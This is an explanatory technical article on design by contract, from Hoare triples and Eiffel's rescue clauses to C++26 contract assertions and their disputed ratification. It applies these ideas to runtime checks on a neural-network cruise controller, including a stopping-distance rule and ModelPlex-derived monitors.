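# Design by contract as a model for monitoring learned components, and what to do when a check fails

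## What is a software contract, and what does breaking one mean?

A software contract is the full set of conditions on how a program component and the code that uses it must behave. The component can be anything from a short function to a large subsystem. Programmers have always relied on such conditions, but they mostly keep them in comments, in manuals or in their heads. Design by contract is the practice of writing as many of them as possible into the program, in a form that can be checked while it runs. The software engineer Bertrand Meyer developed the practice alongside the programming language Eiffel, which dates from 1985 and went on sale in 1986, according to Ecma International's language standard, *Eiffel* (2006).

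Meyer had in mind code that people write line by line. Many systems now contain learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A learned controller is a learned component whose outputs command a machine or trigger actions. Nobody wrote down the rule it follows, so it is not obvious how much of a contract still makes sense for it, or what should happen when a check fails while the machine is moving.

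### Hoare's triples

Contracts descend from attempts to prove programs correct. In 1969 Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, set out to reason about programs as geometers reason about triangles, with axioms and rules of inference. Building on work by Robert Floyd, he described a piece of code by a statement in three parts, which computer scientists now usually write as

{P} code {Q}

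Under a software contract, if the precondition P is true before the code starts, the postcondition Q will be true when the code finishes.

One of Hoare's own examples is division by repeated subtraction. To divide a whole number n by a whole number d, start with a remainder r equal to n and a quotient q equal to 0. As long as r is at least d, subtract d from r and add 1 to q. For 17 divided by 5, r runs through 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q runs through 0, 1, 2 and 3. The postcondition is

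n = q × d + r, and r < d

The equation n = q × d + r holds at the start, because q is 0 and r is n. Each pass subtracts d from r and adds 1 to q, so q × d + r stays the same. The loop ends only when r is smaller than d. This proves the program correct for every pair of numbers on which the loop ends, without running it.

If d is 0, r never shrinks and the loop runs forever. The triple is still true, because it describes the result only if the program finishes. Hoare pointed out that his rules give no way to prove that it will. A programmer who wants an answer every time has to add the precondition d > 0. This matters for machines, because a program that runs forever and never sends a braking command has not broken a postcondition of this kind.

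### Meyer's contracts

Hoare wanted proofs, while Meyer wanted fewer bugs in industrial software and put the conditions into the program text, where the computer could test them during a run. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) explains the scheme with the example of a Paris courier. The customer hands over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. Each side's obligation is the other side's benefit. The courier also has the less obvious benefit of not having to do anything about a parcel of 6 kilograms.

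Eiffel Software's *ET*, a tutorial for the Eiffel language, uses a bank account to show all three kinds of condition that Meyer used. The deposit routine has a precondition that the sum is not negative and a postcondition that the new balance equals the old balance plus the sum. The account as a whole has an invariant, a condition that must stay true over a period of operation. Here, the invariant is that the balance equals the total of all recorded deposits. Meyer's class invariants must hold whenever other code can see the object, which means after its creation and before and after each call from outside. The invariant is allowed to be false during a deposit, after the new entry is added to the list of deposits but before the balance is updated.

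A contract assertion is a condition written in code that checks one part of a contract, and assertions rarely cover the whole contract. *Contracts for C++* (Berne, Doumler and Krzemieński, 2025), the proposal behind the contract checks of C++26, gives examples of what assertions leave out. Binary search requires a sorted list, but checking that the list is sorted would take far longer than the search. When a caller passes one function to another, no check can establish in general that the passed function will return.

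In Meyer's scheme, a condition belongs either in the precondition, where the caller must guarantee it, or in the body of the routine, where the component handles it, and never in both. This goes against defensive programming, the still common habit of testing everything everywhere. Meyer thought that this habit buried the useful code under error checks, which have bugs of their own. Often only the caller can handle a condition sensibly. For example, the code for a general-purpose stack (a pile of stored items) has no information about what should happen when a caller asks for an item and the stack is empty.

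The same reasoning applies when one component replaces another. Meyer allows the replacement to demand less of the caller or to deliver more, but not to demand more or deliver less, because the caller knows only the original terms. Reuse without stated terms can be expensive. Eiffel Software attributes the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996, at a cost of $500 million, to the incorrect reuse of a software module from Ariane 4.

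### Who is to blame

Each condition is the responsibility of one side, so a violation (an occasion when a condition of the contract does not hold) also shows the programmer where to look. According to Eiffel Software's *Design by Contract and Assertions*, if a precondition fails, the bug is in the caller, which should not have made the call. If a postcondition fails, the bug is in the component, because the precondition held and the component still did not meet its obligation. A broken class invariant is also the component's fault, because its own routines left the object in a bad state.

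In this scheme a violation is always a bug, so a program without bugs never fails a check, and removing all its checks would change only its speed. Eiffel therefore lets programmers choose how much to check in each class, from nothing to preconditions only to everything. By default, it checks only preconditions, because the typical error is a call from new code into an old, well-tested library. Eiffel Software recommends full checking during development and usually little or none in the released product.

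Checking a contract at runtime gives a much weaker guarantee than the proof Hoare wanted. Barnett and Schulte (2002), in *Contracts, Components, and their Runtime Verification on the .NET Platform*, treat a contract as a runtime monitor, which is code that checks whether a stated property holds while a component runs. They note that such a monitor verifies only a single execution with its particular inputs. However, it is easy to apply and works on large programs, where proof techniques often fail.

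Blame also assumes that somebody could write a correct condition. *Defensive Checking Versus Input Validation* (Khlebnikov and Lakos, 2020) includes a small C++ function that averages two whole numbers by halving each and then adding a correction. An assertion compares the result with (a + b) / 2 whenever the numbers are small enough to add safely. For −2 and 1, the function returns −1, but (a + b) / 2 gives −0.5, which C++ truncates to 0, so the assertion fails and reveals a bug. The check works because there is a simpler way to calculate the right answer. Most neural networks have no such alternative, and when a network returns something plainly wrong, there is no faulty line of code to correct.

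### Bugs, expected errors and bad input

Even a correct program has to handle deleted files, network failures, and letters typed into number fields for as long as it is in use. Khlebnikov and Lakos distinguish such events from bugs by whether the developer can control them. Developers can control software defects, which should become rarer over time, but they can't make malformed input or missing resources rarer.

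Contract checks and input validation therefore need different mechanisms. A contract check is meant to catch bugs, so the program's owner may switch it off once confident that there are none. Input validation is part of the program's job and must stay on. Khlebnikov and Lakos call it a "bad idea" to use an assertion to test whether a file has opened, because a build without assertions will continue even if the file failed to open. They write from Bloomberg, where internal defect reports showed that this kind of misuse was a frequent cause of major outages. They give no figures and have no data from other companies, but the mistake is easy to make.

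The same condition can be a precondition of one function and an ordinary input check in another. In the rationale that accompanies the C++ proposal, Berne, Doumler and colleagues (2025) imagine a library for building web requests, with two functions that add a field. One has the precondition that the field is valid, while the other checks the field and reports back if it is invalid. A caller that has just built a valid field itself can use the first and skip the check, but a caller holding text from a stranger on the internet needs the second. Khlebnikov and Lakos ask whether someone could prove, at least in principle and from the code alone, that the condition always holds at that point, which nobody could do for a stranger's text.

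Eiffel Software makes much the same distinction, and adds that assertions govern the relation between two software modules, not between a module and a human or an external device. A sensor is an external device, so by this account assertions in a physical machine would not govern the relation between a module and a sensor.

### Eiffel's response to a violation

In Eiffel, if checking is on, a contract violation raises an exception, which stops the routine and passes control to code for abnormal cases. Meyer developed his rules for that code after reading textbooks on other languages and finding some of their examples alarming. In one Ada textbook, a square-root routine that received a negative number printed a message and then returned to its caller as if it had succeeded.

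Meyer's rule is that a routine must either fulfil its contract or fail and report the failure to its caller. A routine may have a "rescue" clause, which runs when an exception occurs and can end in one of two ways. It can put the data back into a consistent state and retry, which runs the routine again from the top, possibly by a different method. Or it can restore the invariant and fail, which raises a new exception in the caller, where the same two options apply. Meyer calls this second option "organized panic". If no routine along the chain of callers retries, the program halts and prints a history of what went wrong.

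A violation ends the program unless somebody has planned a retry. An example in Eiffel Software's *Exception Mechanism* sends a packet of data over a network. If the attempt fails, the rescue clause waits a random 20 to 500 milliseconds and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. Retrying is rare. Eiffel Software counts 16 uses of the mechanism in about 2,000 library classes, many of them for networks and databases.

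A rescue clause has a lighter task than the routine it serves, because it must restore the invariant but need not deliver the postcondition. Meyer compares the routine to a cook, who starts work in a restaurant that is not on fire and has to produce meals, and the rescue clause to a firefighter, who may find the restaurant in flames but only has to put them out.

Meyer contrasts his scheme with Brian Randell's recovery blocks of 1975, which run an alternative implementation of the same task when the original fails. Randell's method first restores the system to its state before the original ran, which Meyer considered unworkable wherever efficiency mattered. A car on the road can't be returned to an earlier state, so whatever takes over has to start from where the car is now.

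### A cruise controller as the running example

Until recently, few researchers had applied any of this to learned components. Okumus, Ramic and Kugele (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on Contract-based Software Design for Dependable Systems*, analysed 288 studies gathered in July 2023 and found two that did. One, by Guissouma and colleagues, concerns lane-keeping assistance in cars. If a model violates its safety contract, the system returns to the previously validated model.

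A simpler case for testing the ideas is a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front. A neural network takes the gap to that car and the speeds of both cars, and returns an acceleration command, which is negative for braking. Hand-written code calls the network many times a second and passes its command to the engine and brakes.

Some of the contract is easy to write. The precondition might be that the gap and the speeds are within the range the sensors can measure, and the postcondition that the command is within what the engine and brakes can deliver. The obvious invariant is that the gap never falls below a safe minimum. This is harder to meet than the bank account invariant, because it must hold even partway through an operation and because it depends on the driver ahead, who is not bound by any contract.

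This example shows the difference between bugs and bad input. The gap comes from a radar, which sometimes returns nonsense, so the calling code has to validate each reading, in every build, for the life of the car. The precondition records what must be true of the gap when it reaches the network after that validation. If a negative gap still reaches the network, the bug is in the calling code.

A condition can also stop being true between the check and the call. Meyer noticed that when several processors share a queue, one caller may check that there is room, but another may fill the queue before the first makes its call. A reading of the gap goes out of date in the same way. If the cars are closing at 10 metres per second, a reading half a second old is wrong by 5 metres.

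Suppose the network returns a command outside the permitted range. If the check is on, the program can halt, as Eiffel programs do by default. It can also log the violation and continue with the bad command in force, or hand control to something else, perhaps a much simpler controller that only keeps a long gap. If somebody switched the check off before release, the program continues and nobody finds out about the violation. C++26 supports all of these responses except handing over control. Ažman, Berne and McDougall (2025) explain that it enforces checks by default but also allows them to be ignored or merely observed. Engineers have to design and build a second controller themselves.

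Halting is often the safest choice for an accounting program, because it keeps wrong figures from getting out. But halting a program that controls a machine does not by itself stop the machine. If the cruise-control program halts when the car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), the car keeps moving with nothing computing its next braking command. Depending on the design of the engine and brakes, the last command may stay in force, or the car may coast towards the one in front. Braking to a stop from that speed at 6 metres per second squared takes five seconds and 75 metres, and either the driver or some working software has to control the brakes throughout.

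## How do C++26 contract checks work, and who decides what a failure does?

C++26 is the 2026 edition of the standard for C++, a language common in software that controls machines. It gives programmers three ways to write a contract assertion. `pre` and `post` go on a function's declaration, which other programmers read to learn how to call the function, and `contract_assert` goes in the function's body. What happens when an assertion fails normally depends on the settings used to compile the program, not on the programmer who wrote the assertion, and these settings can differ between parts of the program.

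### Three kinds of check

The cruise controller might contain this function:

```cpp
double command(double gap, double own_speed, double lead_speed)
    pre (gap >= 0 && gap <= 200)
    post (a : a >= -8 && a <= 3)
{
    double scaled = gap / 200;
    contract_assert (scaled >= 0 && scaled <= 1);
    return network(scaled, own_speed, lead_speed);
}
```

Here `network` is the neural network, the gap is in metres, and `a` is the postcondition's name for the result, an acceleration in metres per second squared. The radar has a range of 200 metres, and the car can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared and accelerate at up to 3.

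Suppose the gap is 50 metres. The program evaluates the precondition after it has passed the arguments to the function and before the body starts. The body divides 50 by 200, and at `contract_assert` the program checks that the result, 0.25, is between 0 and 1. This check guards against somebody fitting a radar with a range of 250 metres and raising the limit in the precondition but forgetting to update the divisor, in which case a gap of 240 metres would come out as 1.2. For the 50-metre gap, the network might return a command of −1.5. The program evaluates the postcondition after the return value exists and the function's local variables have been destroyed, just before the caller gets the result.

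A postcondition, like a Hoare triple, covers only a normal return. The program doesn't run the check if the network code throws an exception or never finishes.

C++ programmers already had a simpler tool, `assert`. According to C++ Stories' *C++26 Contracts* (2026), its main drawbacks are that it sits inside the function, where somebody reading only the declaration won't see it, and that it can only be on or off. When it is off, the compiler skips the condition, which over the years can become code that no longer compiles. Berne and colleagues avoided this by requiring that even an ignored contract assertion compile.

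A check can go wrong even if its condition doesn't evaluate to false. If the condition throws an exception, C++26 treats that as a violation, because the program could not establish that the condition holds. If the condition loops forever, the program hangs. The compiler may also remove a check that contains undefined behaviour, meaning an operation for which C++ prescribes no result. Berne and colleagues give the example of a precondition that a whole number plus 100 is greater than the number. This can be false only if the sum is too large to store, which is undefined behaviour. A compiler may assume that undefined behaviour never happens, conclude that the condition is always true and delete the check, whatever the settings.

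### The four evaluation semantics

Each time the program reaches a contract assertion, it applies one of four evaluation semantics.

| Semantic | Evaluates the condition? | Calls the violation handler after a failure? | Continues after a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignore | No | No | Yes |
| observe | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the handler returns |
| enforce | Yes | Yes | No, the program terminates once the handler returns |
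| quick-enforce | Yes | No | No, the program terminates at once |

Suppose a bug in the calling code passes a gap of −4 metres to `command`. Under ignore, the function scales it to −0.02 and passes that to the network without reporting a violation. Under observe, the precondition fails and the handler logs it. The body still runs, `contract_assert` fails on −0.02, and the handler logs a second violation before the network receives the bad number. Under enforce, the handler logs the first violation and the program ends before the body starts. Quick-enforce ends the program at the same point without a log entry from the handler.

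Under observe, the program continues after a failed check into code that relies on the condition. Suppose a check tests that a memory address is valid and the next line uses the address. Using an invalid address is undefined behaviour, so a compiler might assume the address is valid and delete the check as redundant. C++26 prevents this by treating the handler's return as an event that the compiler must preserve, even if undefined behaviour follows.

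### The violation handler

The whole program shares one violation handler, a function called `handle_contract_violation`. Every compiler comes with a default version, which should print a description of the failure. Programmers can usually replace it by defining their own function with the same name, although a compiler need not allow this.

The handler receives an object that gives the violation's source location, the text of the condition, the kind of check and the semantic in force. The object also records whether the condition was false or threw an exception, and whether the program will terminate afterwards. For a failed precondition, Berne and colleagues recommend giving the caller's location, because the bug should be there.

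The report of a failed check does not include the values that made the condition fail. In an example from C++ Stories, a program tries to read item 10 of a three-item list. The compiler GCC adds code that prints the function's name, the condition `index < values.size()` and the semantic, then ends the program, but it does not print the index, 10. Similarly, a handler in the cruise controller would report that a gap was out of range but not how large the gap was. Engineers who want its value in the log have to record it separately.

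The table assumes that the handler returns normally, but it can also throw an exception. If it throws when `command` gets a gap of −4 under enforce, the exception passes up through the callers until some code catches it, and the program continues from there instead of ending. This is the closest C++26 comes to Eiffel, where a failed routine also raises an exception in its caller.

The result is different if the programmer has marked `command` as `noexcept`, a promise that no exception will leave the function. C++ terminates a program that breaks this promise, and it treats an exception from a function's precondition or postcondition as if it came from inside the function. A handler that throws will therefore end the program even if the caller has code to catch the exception. This also happens under observe, where the program would have kept running if the handler had only logged the problem.

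A program's other threads, which run at the same time, keep running while the handler works. In a car, one thread may keep sending commands to the brakes while another is still reporting a failed check. Several threads may also call the handler at once, and a handler that itself breaks a contract can call itself repeatedly until the program runs out of memory. Berne and colleagues leave it to whoever writes the handler to guard against both problems, because built-in protection would slow down every program.

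### Who chooses the semantic

C++26 leaves the choice of a check's semantics to each compiler, whose documentation must explain how the choice is made. The semantics can be chosen when the program is compiled, when it starts, or while it runs. Two checks in the same function can have different semantics, and so can the same check on two successive calls.

Berne and colleagues recommend that compilers enforce checks by default, so that beginners learn about their mistakes without first having to learn about contracts. But they accept that a compiler may ignore checks when the user asks for faster code. A compiler may also leave out some of the semantics. They give the example of a safety-critical embedded platform whose makers reject the observe semantic because it lets a program keep running after a known violation.

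In GCC 16, the 2026 version of the widely used free compiler, the option `-fcontracts` turns contracts on, and `-fcontract-evaluation-semantic=` selects `ignore`, `observe`, `enforce` or `quick_enforce`. The default is `enforce`, according to wrocpp, a website about C++. This setting applies to a whole source file, so a team can compile one file with `enforce` and another with `ignore`, but it cannot set two checks in the same file differently.

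Mixing files in this way can remove a check from code that was compiled to enforce it. Suppose a small function that checks gaps is in a header, a file whose text goes into every source file that uses it. The team compiles the control code with enforce and the dashboard code with ignore. Each compiled file may then contain its own copy of the function, one with a working check and one without. The linker, which joins the files into one program, normally keeps only one copy, and Berne and colleagues call the choice "effectively random". The control code may therefore end up with the unchecked copy.

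The designers knew about this and accepted it. Banning mixing would have made precompiled libraries very hard to use, and requiring the program to use the stricter copy would have meant changing linkers. Compiler makers are free to add such a requirement. Companies can also inspect the finished program, as some Linux distributors already do to confirm that every part was compiled with the expected security options.

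### Repeated checks and side effects

C++26 allows a program to evaluate the same condition more than once. For instance, the compiler might put a precondition check in both the caller's code and the function. The recommended default is one evaluation. The compiler may also replace a condition with another that always gives the same answer but has no side effects, such as writing to a log or increasing a counter. Side effects in a condition can therefore happen once, several times or never.

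Suppose an engineer wants to tolerate an occasional bad radar reading but flag five in a row, and writes a condition that adds 1 to a counter and tests whether the total is below 5. If the check runs twice per reading, the counter could reach 6 by the third bad reading, and if the side effect is removed, the counter would stay at 0. C++26 makes this mistake difficult by treating outside variables as read-only within a condition, so the obvious version does not compile. The engineer has to count in ordinary code and use the condition only to read and test the total. Berne and colleagues recommend the same fix for a real check in the Clang compiler that counted passes through a loop.

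### Principles behind the design

Berne and colleagues set out sixteen design principles. The most important for learned components is redundancy, which means that, as in Eiffel, a correct program must stay correct without its checks. This makes it reasonable to let someone other than the author switch checks off.

The precondition of `command` fits this principle, because the calling code should already have validated the gap. The postcondition fits less well, because nobody has shown that the network always returns a command between −8 and 3. If engineers rely on the check to keep a command of −20 from reaching the brakes, it isn't redundant, and the test belongs in ordinary code, which no compiler setting can remove.

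Contract assertions must not control the flow of the program. An assertion guarantees no particular behaviour when the program runs, so it is unsuitable for validating input or switching to a fallback controller.

The result of one check must also not affect the result of another, or of the same check on a later call, because any check might be turned off. A check that sets a flag for another check to read would break this rule.

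A program that passes every check may still be wrong, because assertions cover only part of the contract. For example, the postcondition of `command` would accept an acceleration of 3 when the car in front is 10 metres away and braking.

### What the first version leaves out

The designers kept the first version small so that later standards could extend it. C++26 has no invariants, so engineers cannot declare that the gap must never fall below a safe minimum and can only test it at particular points. C++26 also does not let the compiler assume that an unchecked condition is true and optimise on that basis, although earlier designs did. Ignoring a check therefore has the same effect as leaving it out of the program.

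Postconditions cannot refer to old values, so the bank account's postcondition, which compares the new balance with the old, cannot go on the declaration. A programmer can save the old balance at the start of the function and compare it with the new one in a `contract_assert` at the end, but readers of the declaration will not see that check. Assertions also have no stored state of their own. A rule that the acceleration must not jump by more than 2 from one call to the next needs a variable that ordinary code updates even when the check is off.

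Programmers also cannot attach conditions to a function pointer, a variable that holds the address of a function to call. Conditions on the function itself still apply when the program calls it through the pointer.

C++26 also does not allow `pre` or `post` on virtual functions, which have several versions that the program chooses between as it runs. For example, the cruise control might have one version of `command` that uses the network and another that uses a simple formula. Virtual functions are the usual way to make a component replaceable in C++. The committee that writes the standard removed support for contracts on them in February 2025 because the interaction with inheritance was not yet mature, according to wrocpp. Committee member Herb Sutter (2026) reported in June, in *Trip report*, that the committee had added this support to the draft of the next standard, C++29.

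The C++29 design departs from Meyer's scheme, which Eiffel and the language D follow. Meyer's rule is that a replacement function may require less and guarantee more than the original. A call is therefore acceptable if it meets either function's precondition, and the result must satisfy both postconditions. The designers of the C++29 feature argued that this scheme is weak because assertions express only part of a contract. Suppose the original `command` requires a valid gap and a new network version has no written precondition. The missing precondition counts as always true, so the combined precondition can never fail. The check on the gap disappears, although the new network may need a valid gap just as much as the old one.

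In C++29, the program will separately check the conditions on the interface the caller used and those on the version that runs. Schroll (2026), in *Maybe D was wrong on contracts*, found another fault in D after reading the proposal. In the example, an original function accepts positive numbers and promises a positive result, while its replacement accepts any number and promises nothing. Both return the number they were given. If a program passes −1 to the replacement, D reports a violation because the result is not positive. But the original promised a positive result only for positive inputs, so nobody has broken a contract.

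### The dispute over ignorable checks

Critics of the design mainly object that a programmer who writes a check cannot rely on it being enforced. think-cell's *Trip Report* on the February 2025 meeting warned library developers that they could not use standard C++26 contracts to protect security-critical code, because there was no standard way to give some checks a different semantic from the rest. Neațu, Alexandrescu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Make Contracts Reliably Non-Ignorable* that people have to audit the build settings to know whether a check has any effect. They also argued that for some conditions, failing to enforce the check is itself a defect.

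Because a contract assertion may be off, a careful programmer has to write the test twice, once as an assertion for readers and tools and once as an ordinary `if` that always works. The two copies can end up different, as they already are in Neațu and colleagues' illustration. The program has no recommended way to find out which semantic applies, so it cannot skip the second test when the first is on. Many large projects already have a check that is always on, such as Google's `CHECK`, which both the Chromium browser and the machine-learning library TensorFlow use.

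Other critics thought the whole feature was premature. Neațu (2026), in *Are C++ Contracts Ready to Ship in C++26?*, counted more than 20 comments on contracts from national standards bodies and cited a series of critical papers, one of them titled *Contracts make C++ less safe – full stop!* He suggested waiting for C++29. The committee had delayed a large feature before, when it removed "concepts" from the draft of C++11 and brought them back in refined form for C++20. But the critics disagreed about the remedy. Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++ and co-signed an early paper of concerns, has argued against forced termination.

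The first argument for selectable semantics is that contract checks are redundant, so the choice of semantic doesn't change the results of a correct program. Berne's slides for the committee, *Assertion-Control Objects* (2026), illustrate practical reasons as well. Some checks, such as testing that a list is sorted before a binary search, may be too slow for anything but test builds. Adding checks to old code is also risky, because a large program may have been breaking a condition harmlessly for years, and suddenly enforcing it would crash software that people depend on. If the company first runs the check with the observe semantic, it gets a list of violations to fix.

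I think both sides are right about different checks. A test that a list is sorted has to be optional, while a test that guards against corrupted memory should often be mandatory. The original design gave programmers no way to record which checks were optional. Berne has proposed a general solution for C++29, which is to attach labels to individual checks. The label `audit` marks a slow check that runs only if somebody asks for it. `review` turns enforce into observe for a new check, and `terminating` rules out both ignore and observe. Programmers could also put checks into named groups and control each group from the build settings.

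### The votes and the failed ballot

The committee voted in February 2025 to add contracts to the draft of C++26, by 100 to 14 with 12 abstentions. Romania's standards body then asked for a way to make checks reliable. In November 2025 the subgroup responsible for the language's development agreed to pursue a change. It preferred a narrow addition that would let authors mark individual checks as always enforced over other options, which included removing ignore and observe, and dropping contracts altogether. By March 2026 no version of this addition had won enough support.

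That month the committee met in London and completed the standard without the addition, as Sutter reported in *C++26 is done!* (2026). The vote was 114 to 12, with 3 abstentions. Individual experts vote at these meetings, but the national standards bodies give final approval in a separate ballot. C++26 failed that ballot, which every earlier edition of C++ had passed unanimously. Sutter writes in *C++26 is done (again)!* (2026) that five national bodies raised concerns about contracts for the first time and voted against the standard because of them. *Episode 312* (2026) of the programming show ADSP: The Podcast called the affair a "fiasco".

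The committee spent most of a six-day meeting in Búzios, Brazil, in November 2026 on the objections. Several comments asked it to remove contracts, and it voted again to keep them. It did, however, adopt a proposal by Joshua Berne for a label that makes a check impossible to ignore or merely observe. In the cruise controller, the postcondition would become

```cpp
post<std::contracts::controls::enforced>(a : a >= -8 && a <= 3)
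```

If the network returns −20, the program does not continue past this check, whatever settings apply to the rest of the program, so the caller never receives the command. The label lets the author of the check make this decision instead of the people who compile the program, but the author can only require stopping. No corresponding label guarantees a safe command in place of the rejected one.

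The committee approved the revised standard by 111 to 9, with 8 abstentions. Sutter presents the three votes as a rise in support, from 87.7% to 90.5% to 92.5%, excluding abstentions. The votes are not quite comparable, because the first was on contracts alone and the other two were on all of C++26, which an expert might support despite disliking contracts. The failed ballot also showed that a large majority at a committee meeting does not guarantee the support of national bodies.

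As of early December 2026, the second ballot has not yet taken place. GCC 16 came out before the Búzios meeting, so its first release does not have the new label. Programmers using that release still have to write an ordinary `if` for any check that must work in every build.

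## What can be checked at the interface of a learned controller?

Engineers can check a good deal about a learned controller without looking inside it. They wrap the network in an ordinary function, such as `command` in the cruise controller, and write conditions on its inputs and outputs. Range checks alone are weak, but the wrapper can also check that each command leaves the car enough room to stop, because stopping distance depends only on the car's speed and brakes.

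### The wrapper

This fuller version of `command` takes its measurements in a single object:

```cpp
struct Reading {
    double gap;         // metres to the car in front
    double own_speed;   // metres per second
    double lead_speed;  // metres per second
    double age;         // seconds since the measurement
};

double command(const Reading r)
    pre (std::isfinite(r.gap) && std::isfinite(r.own_speed)
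         && std::isfinite(r.lead_speed))
    pre (r.gap >= 0 && r.gap <= 200)
    pre (r.own_speed >= 0 && r.own_speed <= 70)
    pre (r.lead_speed >= 0 && r.lead_speed <= 70)
    pre (r.age >= 0 && r.age <= 0.05)
    post (a : std::isfinite(a))
    post (a : a >= -8 && a <= 3)
    post (a : room_to_stop(r, a))
{
    return network(r.gap / 200, r.own_speed, r.lead_speed);
}
```

The program evaluates the preconditions in the order they appear. The first one rejects infinite values and NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as dividing 0 by 0). The range checks would reject these values too, because any such comparison with NaN is false. But a violation report doesn't include the values, so a separate condition makes the fault easier to identify. GCC's `-ffast-math` option lets the compiler assume that no number is infinite or NaN, so it may delete the finiteness checks.

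The last precondition rejects readings more than 0.05 seconds old. The calling code calculates the age and passes it in. If the condition read the clock itself, it could pass once and then fail when evaluated again.

The `const` before `Reading` is required because a postcondition uses `r`. Berne and colleagues explain this rule with a function that should keep a value between a minimum and a maximum. Its postcondition compares the result with all three parameters. Without the rule, a programmer could set all three to zero inside the function, return zero and pass the check. The body of the cruise controller could likewise overwrite a gap of 10 metres with 200 before the program evaluated `room_to_stop`.

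### The stopping rule

Suppose the car in front starts to brake as hard as it can. The cruise controller can't react until its next call. A command is therefore acceptable if the car can carry it out until then, brake, and still stop behind the other car. This gives the rule

gap ≥ vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

Here v is the car's own speed, w is the speed of the car in front, ρ is the time step between calls and a is the commanded acceleration. b is the braking that the car can always achieve, and c is the hardest possible braking of the car in front. The first two terms are the distance the car covers during the step. The third is its braking distance from its speed at the end of the step, and the last is the distance the car in front covers before it stops.

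Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 39.5 metres behind a car travelling at 25 metres per second, with a time step of 0.1 seconds, b = 6 and c = 8. If the network returns +2, the car covers 3.01 metres during the step, reaches 30.2 metres per second and needs another 76.00 metres to stop. The car in front stops after 39.06 metres. The required gap is 3.01 + 76.00 − 39.06 = 39.95 metres, which is more than 39.5, so the command fails. A command of 0 requires 3.00 + 75.00 − 39.06 = 38.94 metres and passes. The highest command that passes is about +1.1.

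In code, the rule needs two special cases:

```cpp
bool room_to_stop(const Reading& r, double a)
{
    const double step = 0.1, b = 6, c = 8;
    const double v = r.own_speed, w = r.lead_speed;
    a = std::max(a, -b);
    const double next_v = v + a * step;
    const double own_distance = next_v >= 0
        ? v * step + a * step * step / 2 + next_v * next_v / (2 * b)
        : v * v / (-2 * a);
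    return r.gap >= own_distance - w * w / (2 * c);
}
```

The car can brake at 8 metres per second squared in good conditions, but b is only 6 because the car must be able to brake that hard even with worn brakes or on a wet road. If the network commands −8, the function uses −6 in its calculation. The other special case is a car so slow that it stops before the next call, because the general formula would give it a negative speed at the end of the step.

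Because a build may ignore the assertion, the calling code should also test each command in an ordinary `if`. The assertion and the `if` can both call `room_to_stop`, so a change to that function updates both checks.

Sometimes no command can satisfy the postcondition. At these speeds, even a car that brakes immediately needs a gap of 35.94 metres, so if a third car cuts in 30 metres ahead, the postcondition will fail whatever the network returns. The network is not at fault, and neither is the calling code, which can't stop other drivers from changing lanes. Cutting in is an expected event, so ordinary code has to test for it before calling the network.

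### What the rule takes for granted

The rule is only as good as the physics behind it. It depends on these assumptions:

- The car can always brake at 6 metres per second squared. On ice that allows only 2, stopping from 30 metres per second takes 225 metres instead of 75.
- The car in front never slows down faster than 8 metres per second squared. It will if it hits a stationary lorry.
- The controller runs at least every 0.1 seconds, and the engine and brakes respond at once. Real brakes take time to build up pressure, and the formula has no term for this.
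- Both cars stay in one straight lane, and neither reverses.
- The measurements are accurate. At these speeds the gap shrinks by 5 metres per second, so a reading only 0.12 seconds old would be wrong by 0.6 metres. That is enough to make the command of 0 unsafe, although it passed with 0.56 metres to spare.

The rule also works only if b is no larger than c. Suppose the car can brake at b = 8 metres per second squared, but the lorry in front can brake only at c = 2. The car is doing 30 metres per second and the lorry 20. The car would stop in about 56 metres and the lorry in 100, so the rule accepts any gap. But the car gains more than 8 metres on the lorry before their speeds match, so they collide if the gap is 5 metres. When b is no larger than c, this can't happen, because the gap is smallest either at the start or once both vehicles have stopped.

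`room_to_stop` uses only the reading and the command, not the network's weights, training data or structure. It would work equally well on the output of a hand-written formula, and a team can retrain or replace the network without changing the check. For the same reason, the check gives no information about why the network chose a command. It also doesn't show whether the network drives well, since a network that always brakes would pass.

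### Deriving the conditions from a proof

Someone writing such a rule by hand can easily miss a case like the lorry. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) introduced a method that derives runtime conditions from a mathematical model of the machine, once the model has been proved safe.

Their example is a water tank. A controller measures the water level x and sets the flow f into or out of the tank, and it does so at least every ε seconds. The level must never exceed m. The model repeats two steps in a loop. First the controller picks any flow between −1 and (m − x)/ε, and then the level changes at the rate f for at most ε seconds. The safety claim is

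0 ≤ x ≤ m → [model] 0 ≤ x ≤ m

The square brackets mean that the condition following them holds after every possible run of the model. Mitsch and Platzer compare this to a Hoare triple, but here the "code" between the two conditions includes the physics of the water. The main step of the proof is that in ε seconds the level can rise by at most ε × (m − x)/ε = m − x, so it can reach m but not pass it. This holds for each turn of the loop and therefore for any number of turns.

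The model doesn't specify how the controller picks a flow within the limits, so the proof covers every controller that stays within them, including a neural network. A runtime check must still confirm that the real controller does so. ModelPlex starts from the condition that at least one run of the model leads from the values before a decision to the values after it. It turns this condition into plain arithmetic, without loops or differential equations, and proves that the translation is correct. For the tank, the result is essentially the limit on f. If there is room for 2 more litres and the controller runs every 4 seconds, it may add at most half a litre per second.

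ModelPlex can also check whether the world behaves as the model predicts. In the cruise controller, if the speed of the car in front falls by more than 0.8 metres per second between two readings a tenth of a second apart, that car is braking harder than 8 metres per second squared, and the proof no longer applies. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), this sets ModelPlex apart from the older Simplex monitors, which check only whether control decisions are safe. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to machines whose sensors reveal only part of their state.

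When the model is wrong, Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee that emergency action will start early enough only if they know how far the real machine can deviate from the model. Without such a bound, the monitor still detects deviations when it takes a reading, but the emergency action is not guaranteed to start in time.

### A test on neural car control

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied this method to a problem very similar to the cruise controller. A neural network controls a car in a single lane by choosing whether to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. A second car can do anything within its physical limits. They used KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about machines of this kind, to prove that the cars never collide, however long the trip lasts. The proof covers any values of braking power, reaction time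 and top speed that meet a few general constraints, including that b is no larger than c.

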